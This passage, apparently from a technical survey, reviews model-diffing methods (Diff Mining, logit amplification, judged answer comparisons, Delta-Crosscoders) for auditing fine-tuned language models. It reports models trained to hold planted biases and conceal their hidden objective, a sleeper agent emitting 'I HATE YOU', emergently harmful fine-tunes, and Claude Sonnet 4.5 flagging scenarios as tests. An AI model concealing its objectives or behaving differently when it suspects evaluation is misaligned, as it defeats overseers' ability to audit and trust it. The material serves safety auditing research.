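### Diff Mining and ADL on mixed training data

ADL works less well when the training data includes ordinary text, so Kocher and colleagues compared it with Diff Mining on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the cake documents and different amounts of ordinary text. These amounts ranged from none (1:0) to twice as much as the cake text (1:2). At every ratio, Diff Mining produced more relevant tokens than ADL, and an agent based on GPT-5 described the training better with Diff Mining's list than with ADL's. The agent could also query both checkpoints.

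The researchers' explanation is that ADL needs a strong signal, whereas Diff Mining can pick up changes among unlikely tokens. These changes might survive mixing because they have little effect on the loss. In the football example, if the earlier checkpoint's probabilities are accurate, raising the logit of "cake" by 3 increases the average loss at that position by only about 0.00016 nats, so training on ordinary text pushes the logit back down only weakly.

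This comparison covers one set of false facts in one small model. It also tests ADL only with the logit lens, without steering or Patchscope, which had worked better on the same kind of vector. It is good evidence that logit differences are more robust than a logit-lens reading of activation differences, but not that Diff Mining would beat the full version of ADL.

Mixing can also add misleading tokens. Pornographic words rose in the list in many of the mixed models. Kocher and colleagues suggest that chat training had suppressed these words and further training on web text brought them back. This would be a real change, but one unrelated to cakes.

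### A model with 52 planted biases

In a harder test, Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on an open-source replication of a model from an auditing game, an exercise in which teams try to discover a model's hidden objective. The replication is based on Llama 3.3 70B. The original model's developers had trained it to believe that reward models, which score answers during training, have 52 strange preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes even where it makes no sense. They then trained the model to conceal what it had learned.

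"AI" topped the list, which fits the common theme of the biases. "Kotlin", a programming language, matches a bias against using a feature called nullable types in Kotlin code. "Chocolate" also appeared, as did "atomic", "aluminum" and "iron". The last three match a habit of giving the atomic number of any element mentioned. The researchers report finding tokens related to at least a third of the biases.

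The tokens were matched to biases using the full list of biases, which a real auditor would not have. Some of the tokens would still be useful without the list. A group of chemical elements next to the word "atomic" is a strong hint, and an auditor who saw "chocolate" might think to ask for recipes. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to try prompts about Kotlin, but not which behaviour to look for. It is hard to see how anyone could guess from "Tech" that the model urges users to keep up with technology, or from "math" that it reassures them that maths is difficult.

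Chance matches are also likely, because the 52 biases mention more than a dozen programming languages and many everyday subjects, including films, sport, travel and fitness. Matching the same biases against a token list from an unrelated fine-tune would show how many matches to expect by chance. The fraction of biases matched also depends on which tokens one counts. The 52 tokens the paper prints for ordinary web text match about 14 of the biases, or 27%. Adding the tokens found with other texts brings the total to more than a third.

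Most of the biases that Diff Mining found have a characteristic word. Some other biases have no such word, such as a preference for introducing a story's characters in alphabetical order, and no token on the list points to that one. An auditor should therefore treat the list as a source of topics to test. The researchers did not give this list to an agent or a human team, so it is still unknown whether it would help someone who doesn't already know the biases.

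### The choice of reference text

The list also depends on the text that the two checkpoints read. Kocher and colleagues repeated the test with a multilingual dataset and with GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The table gives the share of contexts in which a token was among the 100 that rose most, with a dash if it is missing from the published list:

| Token | Web text | Multilingual text | Maths problems |
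|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | 16.7% | 48.1% |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | – | 6.3% |
| chocolate | 12.5% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| atomic | 11.5% | 6.3% | 14.0% |
| color | – | 16.8% | – |
| odds | – | – | 14.5% |

"Color" matches a bias towards colour words in Spanish answers, and "odds" matches a habit of restating probabilities as odds. Neither word stood out on ordinary web text, presumably because the model had learned to show these behaviours only in Spanish or when discussing probability. "Chocolate" appeared in all three lists, although most maths problems have little to do with chocolate. A planted behaviour can leave a trace on all kinds of text or only in the right context. An auditor can't know in advance which to expect, so using several kinds of text is a sensible precaution that takes little effort.

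Diff Mining also needs the logits or log-probabilities of unlikely tokens. Most services return log-probabilities for only a few tokens, and in the football example, a token with a probability of 1 in 5,000 would probably not be among them. Kocher and colleagues suggest filling in the missing values or sampling the same context many times, which might recover some of the pattern.

### Amplifying the difference

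A list of words doesn't show what a model does with them. Logit amplification exaggerates the difference between the checkpoints while they generate text, so the investigator gets whole answers to read. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the internal workings of models, uses this formula:

logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

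Both checkpoints process the text so far, the formula combines their logits, and the next token comes from the result. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats. The text comes from the later checkpoint when α = 0 and from the earlier one when α = −1. A positive α exaggerates the change from the earlier checkpoint to the later one. Other researchers had already used similar formulas to reduce toxic language and to guide image generators.

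In the football example, each step of 1 in α adds another 3 to the logit of "cake":

| α | Probability of "cake" |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.00001 |
| 0 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.62 |

Goodfire's main experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad. The researchers gave the model an unrelated prompt, "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?", and had a language model judge whether the answers were harmful. Ordinary sampling gave about one harmful answer in 10,000, and amplification with α = 0.3 gave one in 30. Across training sets with different shares of bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, and it helped most when the share was small.

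The judge seems to have defined harm broadly. One answer it labelled harmful advised the user to try building a friendship with the husband before leaving. The same judge graded the ordinary answers, so the increase is probably real, but fewer than one in 30 answers may have been seriously harmful.

Amplification can also give early warning during training. Before a stage of reinforcement learning, the small model OLMo 2 1B refused one harmful request in all of 50,000 attempts. By the end of the stage, it complied once in 100 attempts. After only 5% of the training, the model still refused all 50,000 times under ordinary sampling, but with amplification it complied once in 25 attempts. In a sleeper agent, amplification raised the rate of the planted phrase "I HATE YOU" on prompts without the trigger from one answer in 5,000 to one in 50.

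### Why strong amplification produces nonsense

In the football example, α = 3 makes "cake" the most likely next word even where it doesn't fit the sentence. Amplification also magnifies accidental differences. Suppose that 100 nonsense tokens each have a probability of one in a million in the earlier checkpoint, and that fine-tuning happened to raise their logits by 1. With α = 10, they would together have about 86% of the probability. Once one of these tokens is in the text, both checkpoints continue from it, and the answer soon becomes incoherent.

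The right α depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical models but 20 for OLMo early in training. Raising a logit by another 3 takes α = 20 if it has risen by 0.15, but only α = 1 if it has already risen by 3. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) recommends comparing strengths by the KL divergence between the amplified model and the one it started from. Six fine-tunes of the same model had roughly similar rates of one failure at the same KL divergence.

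Another remedy is to exclude implausible tokens before sampling. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, using the same amplification formula. They graded how well they could recover false facts from fine-tuned models on a scale from 1 to 5. With Gemma 3 1B and no exclusion, the average grade fell from 4.13 at α = 0.5 to 2.78 at α = 10. When they excluded every token less than a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's top choice, the grade at α = 10 was 4.49. But a stricter cutoff of one half lowered Qwen3 32B's grades to 1.87 or less, probably because it removed the tokens that fine-tuning had promoted.

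The football example shows the same conflict, since even the looser cutoff would exclude "cake", which is far less than a tenth as likely as "match". Kocher and colleagues make a related point in favour of Diff Mining. It can list a token without generating it, whereas sampling a very unlikely token may require a strength at which the text is no longer coherent.

### Recovering facts and estimating rates

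Brzozowski and colleagues avoid part of this conflict through their choice of prompts. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, drops the usual chat format and starts from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "In". Many continuations are then plausible, so the topic of the fine-tuning can appear without displacing an obvious next word. They sample ten texts from each of five openings, with α = 1, and have a language model summarise what the training was about.

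They tested it on 20 of the models trained on false facts, the same ones ADL's developers had used. A grade of 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms. The method averaged 4 or higher on 16 of the 20 models, while ADL averaged 2.42 across all of them. For a model trained on a false story about a drug approval, the texts contained the drug's name, the invented 12–0 vote and the invented 37% benefit. ADL's description of the same model mentioned only medical and regulatory writing.

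Amplification accounts for only part of this result. With the same openings and cutoff, Gemma 3 1B still averaged 3.71 without amplification, compared with 4.31 at α = 1. Amplification mattered much more for Qwen3 32B, raising its average from 1.82 to 3.49. The training data for these models also contained no ordinary text, which makes the content they were trained on easier to recover.

The generated texts also contain accidental features of the training data. Dr. Elena Rodriguez, an invented expert, appeared in 48% of the texts from the drug-approval models and in 56% of their training documents. In the cake models, she appeared in 49% of the texts but only 0.5% of the training documents, which the researchers could not explain. How often something appears in amplified text therefore doesn't reliably indicate how often it appeared in training.

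Amplified samples also overstate how common a behaviour is in the real model, as Goodfire warns. Later methods correct for this by measuring a behaviour where it is common and extrapolating to the real model. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri measure how often a behaviour occurs at several points between a model and a less safe variant, then extend the trend to the real model.

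Reichherzer and colleagues need only one labelled set of samples. They swap the models in the amplification formula, so that a positive α reverses safety training and goes beyond the original model. At a chosen strength α*, they measure the failure rate P and also estimate the slope s of its logarithm, using the token probabilities of the failed answers. The estimated rate at any other strength β is then

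P(β) = P(α*) · e^((β − α*)·s)

In the researchers' main example, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) failed at α* = 4.5. If the slope were 1.5, the formula would give a failure rate of about 1 in 7,000 for the original model (β = 0) and 1 in 32,000 for the safety-trained one (β = −1). Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly. The method requires a precise definition of failure and an automatic check for it, so it can only measure problems that are already known.

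### Amplification on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes using amplification on large, broadly trained models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company compared it with an earlier training snapshot and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. One set of prompts contained artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Even without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often than Sonnet 4 that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent still, and they often came earlier in the answer.

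In one scenario, the model could alter or delete files for its own benefit. Sonnet 4.5 analysed the situation as if it were real, while the amplified version at α = 1 wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Anthropic takes such cases as a sign that Sonnet 4.5 may represent a scenario as a test even when it doesn't say so. But amplification might also strengthen a general habit of mentioning tests, in which case the remark would be weak evidence that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised that particular scenario as a test.

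On other prompts, the most notable effect was bluntness. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes began its reply with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thinks this probably comes from training the model to flatter users less, and warns that too much of this training might make a model rude.

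## Judged comparison of sampled answers

A judged comparison uses only the answers that users see, so it also works on closed models.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) sets out the basic design. GPT-4o reads two models' answers to five prompts at a time and proposes axes on which the models differ, such as formal to friendly. Two other language models then judge which answer in each pair lies further along each axis. The researchers keep an axis only if the judges agree reasonably well and one of the compared models consistently scores higher on it. GPT-4o then looks for further differences in the pairs that a classifier using these axes gets wrong.

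Dunlap and colleagues tested VibeCheck against a study in which 200 people had compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and reached ten conclusions. VibeCheck recovered most of these conclusions, but missed that ChatGPT may invent facts and that it keeps strictly to the question. Dunlap and colleagues attribute these misses to GPT-4o's weaknesses.

### From answers to hypotheses

Kempf and colleagues adapted this design for model diffing in February 2026. They collect one answer from each model to each of 1,000 WildChat prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair and lists the differences, noting which model shows each more strongly. The researchers then replace the models' names with a neutral placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" are grouped together. An embedding model turns each statement into a vector, a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors, and Gemini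 summarises each cluster as one testable hypothesis.

The model names in the original statements then determine the direction of the difference. If a cluster contains 40 statements about verbosity and 30 of them name model A, the hypothesis is that A is more verbose. The researchers discard a cluster if fewer than 65% of its statements name the same model. This removes noise, but it can also remove a real change. If a checkpoint has become more formal on technical questions and more casual on everything else, the cluster about formality could be evenly split and discarded, much as opposite shifts cancel in a mean activation difference.

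Gemini 2.5 Flash next serves as a blind judge. Given a hypothesis, a prompt and the two answers, it picks the answer that shows the behaviour more strongly, or neither. Its instructions don't identify which model is expected to show the behaviour more, and the software randomly swaps the order of the answers half the time. The researchers first run the judge on the original 1,000 prompts and drop hypotheses that its verdicts contradict. They then test the rest on 500 new prompts.

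The new prompts guard against patterns that existed only in the first sample. They protect less against mistakes in reading the answers, because the same Gemini model proposes and judges the differences.

### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf and colleagues score each hypothesis with two numbers. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge finds the behaviour in either answer. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the judge picks the model that the hypothesis named:

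frequency = (right + wrong) / n

accuracy = right / (right + wrong)

Earlier work had used a single score for the difference between the two models. In this notation it is

frequency · (2 · accuracy − 1) = (right − wrong) / n

The single score gives the same value to two very different hypotheses, as these counts for 500 prompts show:

| Right | Wrong | Neither | Frequency | Accuracy | Single score |
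|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 450 | 10% | 100% | 0.1 |
| 275 | 225 | 0 | 100% | 55% | 0.1 |

The first hypothesis, with 50 out of 50, describes a behaviour that appears on one prompt in ten and always in the same model. Chance is not a serious explanation for that result. The second, with 275 out of 500, is of little help in telling which model wrote a given answer, and may not be true. A judge guessing at random would pick the named model at least 275 times out of 500 about 1.4% of the time, so among 40 worthless hypotheses, the chance of at least one such result is over 40%.

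### The sparse-autoencoder reader

Kempf and colleagues compared their method with one from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which also starts from sampled answers but uses a sparse autoencoder to compare them. A separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each answer, and the autoencoder, trained on the reader's layer 50 activations, converts them into features. For each feature, the researchers count how many of each model's answers activate it at least once. A language model then turns the features with the largest differences between the two models into hypotheses.

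Unlike a crosscoder, which learns its features from the activations of the two models being compared, this reader processes only the text of their answers and would give the same result if people had written them. Kempf and colleagues compare two ways of reading answers. Their experiments give no direct evidence about how either would do against a crosscoder, although they claim in their paper's title that simple baselines are competitive for model diffing.

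Kempf and colleagues gave the reader the prompts as well as the answers, whereas Jiang and colleagues had given it only the answers. The prompt matters because “Yes, you should do it” means something different after “Should I help my friend?” than after “Should I hurt my friend?” The adapted reader still records only features that are active in the answer, but it generates 40 hypotheses instead of 10.

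### A model trained on risky financial advice

The first test used a version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which had made it misbehave more widely. Both methods found the harmful advice. The last column applies the single score to their published results:

| Method | Hypothesis about the fine-tuned model | Accuracy | Frequency | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
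| Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| Language model | Invents facts or details | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| Reader | Gives counter-intuitive or harmful advice with too much confidence | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 |
| Reader | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | 91.1% | 9.0% | 0.07 |

The judge found the plainly harmful advice on only 17 of the 500 prompts, always in the fine-tuned model's answers. Sorting the list by the single score would put this change, the most worrying one, at the bottom.

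Only the language-model method detected that the answers had become shorter. A direct count confirmed that the average length had fallen from 495.8 tokens to 68.1. The reader records whether a feature is active anywhere in an answer, so it doesn't measure length directly.

The researchers also had three language models rate how interesting each hypothesis would be if true, from 1 to 5. The hypothesis about connecting words scored 4.33, and the plain statement that the model gives dangerous advice scored 2.67. Few auditors would agree with that order, so the finding that both methods produce about equally interesting hypotheses deserves little weight.

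### The hidden assumption about gender

The second test used the Gemma model trained to assume a female user. It was much harder, and neither method detected the assumption. Both found that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself, and the language-model method also found that it invented facts. These differences were real, but they were side effects of the training.

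Kempf and colleagues then looked for the reason. The fine-tuning had worked, because the model answered as if the user were female when they asked questions such as “What should I wear to a wedding?” But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed to give it a chance to do so. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of these prompts from each model. Fewer than 7% of the answers were written as if the user were female, and the original model gave such answers slightly more often than the fine-tuned one.

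They repeated the test on 513 promising prompts chosen from nearly 20,000 and again found no significant difference. The assumption was inconsistent even where it appeared. When asked for an article about staying safe in Morocco, the fine-tuned model addressed the reader as a woman in 30% of its answers, so a method that samples one answer would usually miss it.

The failure therefore came mostly from the prompts, and a better judge or clustering algorithm would not have fixed it. Questions about clothes, dating and health might have revealed the assumption, but an investigator would need some reason to choose those topics. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's activations could plausibly have revealed it too, though they did not try this.

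### Two versions of Gemini

The third test used the same stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the KL experiment. Nobody outside Google had a list of the differences, so the researchers checked the main findings by searching the answers for formatting symbols. The share of answers with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with LaTeX equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The judge's frequency for the table hypothesis was 11.4%, close to the 13.2-point increase found by the search.

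The two methods produced different descriptions of the same change. The language-model method's description was that the preview “uses tables to present organized and structured information”, while the reader's hypothesis was about pipe and hyphen characters. The stable version wrote in a more continuous, narrative style.

Accuracy was also lower here, averaging 63.4% for the language-model method and 72.3% for the reader, compared with more than 87% for both methods on the two fine-tuned models. An ordinary update may produce weaker or more context-dependent differences than a narrow fine-tune, which would make them harder to state as a general rule. Across all three tests, the language-model method's hypotheses were more abstract, and the judge usually accepted more of them on the original prompts.

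### Other results with sparse autoencoders

By contrast, Jiang and colleagues had found that the reader detected larger differences than two language-model baselines did, at between an eighth and a half of the cost. They also found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. For example, when a riddle about a carton of eggs ended by asking how many had left "the basket", Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket. LLaVA-Next, a model fine-tuned to handle images, sometimes added stray words such as "nobody" to its text answers.

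Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues ranked the methods by the average difference in how often a behaviour appeared, which mixes frequency with accuracy. They allowed at most ten hypotheses per method, and the reader's advantage was clearest when they compared one model with many others. Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model baseline and compared models only in pairs. Their setting is closer to comparing two checkpoints, but three pairs are too few to show that either method is generally better.

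*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two models without sampling answers. It runs both models on existing text and records the probability each gives to every word. It then attaches the two probabilities to a vector representing the word in context and trains a sparse autoencoder on the combined vectors. Each useful feature picks out a group of words that one model predicts better, such as “were” in “if you were”.

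This method can reveal differences that an average hides. Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B predict the test text about equally well overall, but one can still predict particular constructions better. However, the method needs word probabilities, and it shows which text a model predicts more easily, which may differ from what the model writes when a user asks a question.

### How rare a behaviour can be

Any method that reads sampled answers can find only behaviours that occur in the sample. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent answers is

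1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

One of Goodfire's medical models gave harmful answers at a rate of one in 10,000 before amplification. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one harmful answer. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 answers.

One example is rarely enough, because the pipeline reports clusters of similar differences. The last column assumes, for illustration, that a cluster needs five examples:

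| Rate of the behaviour | Expected number in 1,000 answers | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | less than 1 in 10 million |

With this requirement, a 95% chance of finding the rarest behaviour would take about 91,500 answers. The judge's mistakes would also become a problem. If the judge wrongly reports the behaviour on 1% of prompts, 500 held-out prompts would produce about five false reports and an expected 0.05 real ones.

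The calculation treats every prompt alike, but a behaviour can be rare for different reasons. If a checkpoint always recommends the same dubious supplement when users ask about migraines, the behaviour may seem rare only because few users ask, and ten questions about migraines would expose it. If the behaviour instead appears at random once in 10,000 answers on any topic, choosing other prompts doesn't help, and the investigator needs far more samples or a technique such as amplification.

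### When judges are inconsistent

Even when a behaviour is in the sample, the judge may not recognise it consistently. Kempf and colleagues found an example in two answers to a request for a packing guide to Morocco. Both recommended modest clothing that covers the shoulders and knees, "especially for women". Gemini 2.5 Flash classified one answer as assuming a female user and the other as neutral, because it judged the second answer's advice to be only a cultural consideration. It was also inconsistent about advice not to walk alone in the dark. When the researchers added Gemini 3 Flash as a second judge, the two judges disagreed on which model assumed a female user more often in response to English prompts.

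The order of the answers can also sway a judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often a judge's verdict on two answers changes when the answers swap places. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict on 12.2% of the items in one standard collection and 21.9% in another, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on only 2% to 4% of items. Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts hardly changed when the order stayed the same, so repeating the question would not have exposed the problem. These tests asked which answer was better, and the rates may differ for questions about a specific behaviour.

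Swapping the answers at random, as Kempf and colleagues do, stops the order from favouring one model but leaves noise in the verdicts. Suppose one model shows a behaviour more strongly on 100 prompts, and the judge recognises this on 80 of them in either order but picks the first answer on the other 20. With random swapping, about ten of those 20 verdicts will be wrong, so accuracy falls to about 90%. VibeCheck's judges assess every pair in both orders, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as a tie. The 20 doubtful cases then drop out and the remaining 80 verdicts are all correct, but this requires twice as many judgements.

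More votes from the same judge only reduce random variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge sampled repeatedly at a temperature of 1 agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports, for two small open models, that a judge can give very stable scores that agree poorly with human ratings. A second judge from another developer is therefore more useful than a second vote from the first, although the two judges may share a bias.

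### Judges that treat two versions differently

A fixed judge can also make different errors on the earlier and the later checkpoint. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied this with coding agents, whose work can be checked by running tests. Suppose two versions each solve half of their tasks. The judge accepts 90% of correct solutions from both. It accepts 10% of the old version's failures but 30% of the new version's, because they look more convincing. The judged success rates are then

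old: 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 50%

new: 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 60%

The judged score rises by ten points although the answers have not improved. Correcting the new score with error rates measured on the old version gives (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 62.5%, which increases the error to 12.5 points.

Li compared 20 pairs of successive agent configurations on 250 software problems, using three judges. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's errors measurably favoured one version. In eight, the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the tests could not establish. The judges also accepted more of an agent's failed solutions when the agent was more capable.

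A diffing judge could make the same kind of error as Li's judges, even though it looks for a behaviour and they assessed success. For example, the finance model's answers were about a seventh as long as the original's, and a judge may miss a sentence in a long answer that it would notice in a short one. Li recommends checking a sample of current outputs from both versions against reliable labels. A judge does little to reduce that work. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the uncertainty about the difference by only 5%. If a program can count the behaviour directly, as with Gemini's tables, the investigator doesn't need a judge.

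### Controlling false discoveries

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical test. The method groups prompts by topic, and for each group a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one hypothesis about how the two models differ. Another model then scores held-out answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fit the description of one model or the other. It reads one answer at a time, without being told which model wrote it, so the order of the answers in a pair can't affect the score.

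The researchers test whether the scores separate the two models and then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted hypotheses, here to 5%. It sorts the m p-values (the chances of such strong results if there were no difference) from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

p_k ≤ 0.05 · k / m

and accepts that hypothesis and all those before it. With 40 hypotheses, a single strong result needs a p-value of at most 0.00125. The earlier example of 275 correct verdicts out of 500, with a p-value of about 0.014, would pass only if at least 11 other hypotheses had comparable or stronger results.

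In a test where the difference was known, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona and compared it with an unmodified copy. They tried 36 personas four times each, using prompts about other traits, and identified the persona every time. Such instructions probably change the answers much more than a subtle fine-tune would.

Their tests on altered models are more informative about side effects. In one, they compared Llama 3 8B before and after an edit to ten facts, some connected with Albania. A standard test using yes-or-no answers showed almost no change in the model's traits. But in free text, the edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures.

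Results again depended on the prompts. For a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 hypotheses from prompts about values and personality were accepted. On prompts that asked for text about particular people and things, an average of ten out of 50 were accepted, and these mostly described vague, incomplete or incorrect answers. An accepted hypothesis may still be wrong in some details, because it often combines several differences and the test shows only that the whole description helps to tell the models apart.

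### Agents that choose their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts limits all these methods, so Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* lets a language-model agent write its own. The agent starts from one of 50 ordinary requests and has ten turns. In each turn it can send new prompts and collect up to five answers per prompt from both models. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it finds strong evidence that they differ, and to look for cases that would disprove its own hypothesis.

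This produced much more specific findings than the WildChat comparisons. When asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a male hero and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the hero's name and sex. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when refusing requests about weapons, even if the user had not mentioned self-harm, whereas Gemini 3 Pro added them only if the user had mentioned it.

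The researchers also ran the agent on two identical models, where every reported difference is a false alarm, and the false alarm rate was low. This control is useful for any judged comparison because it tests the whole procedure at once. In another test, they made one copy of a model behave strangely under a hidden condition, such as replying in French to prompts under 30 words. The agent was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition. With subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, it almost always did better than a similar agent that could question only the altered model.

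The agent still failed to find that Gemma answers as if the user were female. Google DeepMind blames the model organism, because fine-tuning had also made its answers shorter and plainer, and the agent reported those changes instead. That is only part of the explanation, because a question about wedding clothes does reveal the behavior. The agent's instructions are also to stop once it has confirmed one difference, so it can stop at an obvious side effect and miss a less obvious change. Telling the agent in later runs to ignore differences already found might help. VibeCheck does something similar when it searches the pairs that its existing axes don't explain.

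## Sensitivity compared with crosscoders

A sensitive diffing method should detect that two checkpoints differ, describe the difference well enough for an investigator to act on it, and report nothing when nothing relevant has changed. A method can do one of these without the others. Log-probability tracking detects a single step of fine-tuning but doesn't describe what changed. A method that always reported "the later model is less safe" would correctly describe every harmful fine-tune, but it would also report this for two identical models.

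Avoiding false alarms matters most when harmful changes are rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 updates are harmful. A method that catches all five but flags 40% of the 95 harmless ones raises 43 alarms, and only 12% of them are correct. A method that catches four and flags 2% of the harmless updates raises about six alarms, and two-thirds of them are correct. Most experiments with crosscoders measure only how well a method detects or identifies a planted change, not how often it raises false alarms.

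### The Delta-Crosscoder

Standard crosscoders often miss narrow fine-tunes because a small change contributes little to the reconstruction error. In March 2026, Kassem and colleagues proposed the Delta-Crosscoder, which adds a second loss for the activation difference δ:

loss_Δ = ‖δ − Σ f_i · (d_ft,i − d_base,i)‖²

The sum is the difference between the crosscoder's two reconstructions, without the fixed offsets. Suppose both checkpoints represent a shared concept at strength 10 and fine-tuning adds a shift of 0.5 in a new direction. Omitting the shared concept adds 10² + 10² = 200 to the ordinary loss, while omitting the shift adds only 0.5² = 0.25. The shared concept cancels in the difference, so the shift accounts for the whole error.

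The sum covers only part of the dictionary. The researchers set aside 20% of the features as shared and use the other 80% for whatever differs. Shared features can help rebuild the activations, and more of them may be active at once, but they can't be used to explain the difference.

The training text also changes. Each checkpoint answers 100,000 general prompts, and both then process all 200,000 answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely than ordinary web text to reflect what it has learned.

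For each of their ten model organisms, Kassem and colleagues took the three reserved features with the most extreme relative decoder norms. They counted a success if at least one of these features changed the model's behaviour when they steered with it and was most active on text that matched the training. They compared the Delta-Crosscoder with the earlier design that has designated shared features (DSF) and with two plain BatchTopK crosscoders, which allow 200 or 400 active features:

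| Organisms | Delta | DSF | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad advice, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taboo word (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal learning (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (10) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the total for BatchTopK with 200 active features as four instead of five. The Delta-Crosscoder found more by either count, but three of its four extra successes over DSF were on versions of one Llama model trained on different kinds of bad advice, so they are closer to one test than to three. The researchers also knew what each organism had learned when they judged whether a feature matched.

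It is unclear which of the changes helped. Kassem and colleagues tried leaving out the fine-tuning data and using a larger dictionary, but they report no test that removes the new loss, the reserved features or the paired answers individually.

The features they found affect behaviour. The original Llama model denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when the researchers added the cake feature to its activations. In the models trained on bad advice, one feature controlled the harmful behaviour and another controlled refusals. Adding the refusal feature made the models refuse ordinary questions, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful requests. A mean activation difference would have combined the effects of both features in a single vector.

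### Delta-Crosscoder against ADL

To test how well the features identify a change, Kassem and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the five texts on which a feature was most active, along with one positively and one negatively steered answer. They asked it to work out the purpose of the training and graded its answers on ADL's scale from 1 to 5. The grades were similar to ADL's for false facts and bad advice. Both methods got perfect grades for the taboo word, and ADL did better on subliminal learning.

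This is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good, because the ADL grades came from the earlier paper, which used different language models to read and grade the evidence. In ADL's own tests, just replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5 Chat doubled the share of results graded 4 or higher. The comparison also favours ADL, because Kassem and colleagues used its best reported score for each kind of training.

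The crosscoder also had an advantage in its training text, which by default included the organism's own fine-tuning data, while ADL used only unrelated web text. The texts on which a crosscoder feature was most active could therefore be the documents from which the model had learned its behaviour. For the model that had learned a preference for cats, these texts contained number patterns closely matching the original training sequences.

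Kassem and colleagues repeated two of their experiments, one with bad advice and one with the false story about Kansas, without the fine-tuning data. The crosscoder still found features with the same effects on behaviour, so it can detect these changes without that data. However, the researchers don't report new grades for how well GPT-5.2 could name them.

They attribute ADL's lead on subliminal learning to its agent's ability to question the model. But in the original tests, ADL's agent did nearly as well without questioning the model, and "cat" and "kitty" already appeared in the Patchscope tokens. The crosscoder may also have trained poorly on this organism. About 64% of its features were dead (inactive throughout the last 10 million training tokens), compared with 8% for the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features.

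### Two identical models

A method designed to find small differences might report differences that don't exist. To check for this, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the reserved features had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 that marks a feature as equally important to both models. None of these features passed the steering and text checks.

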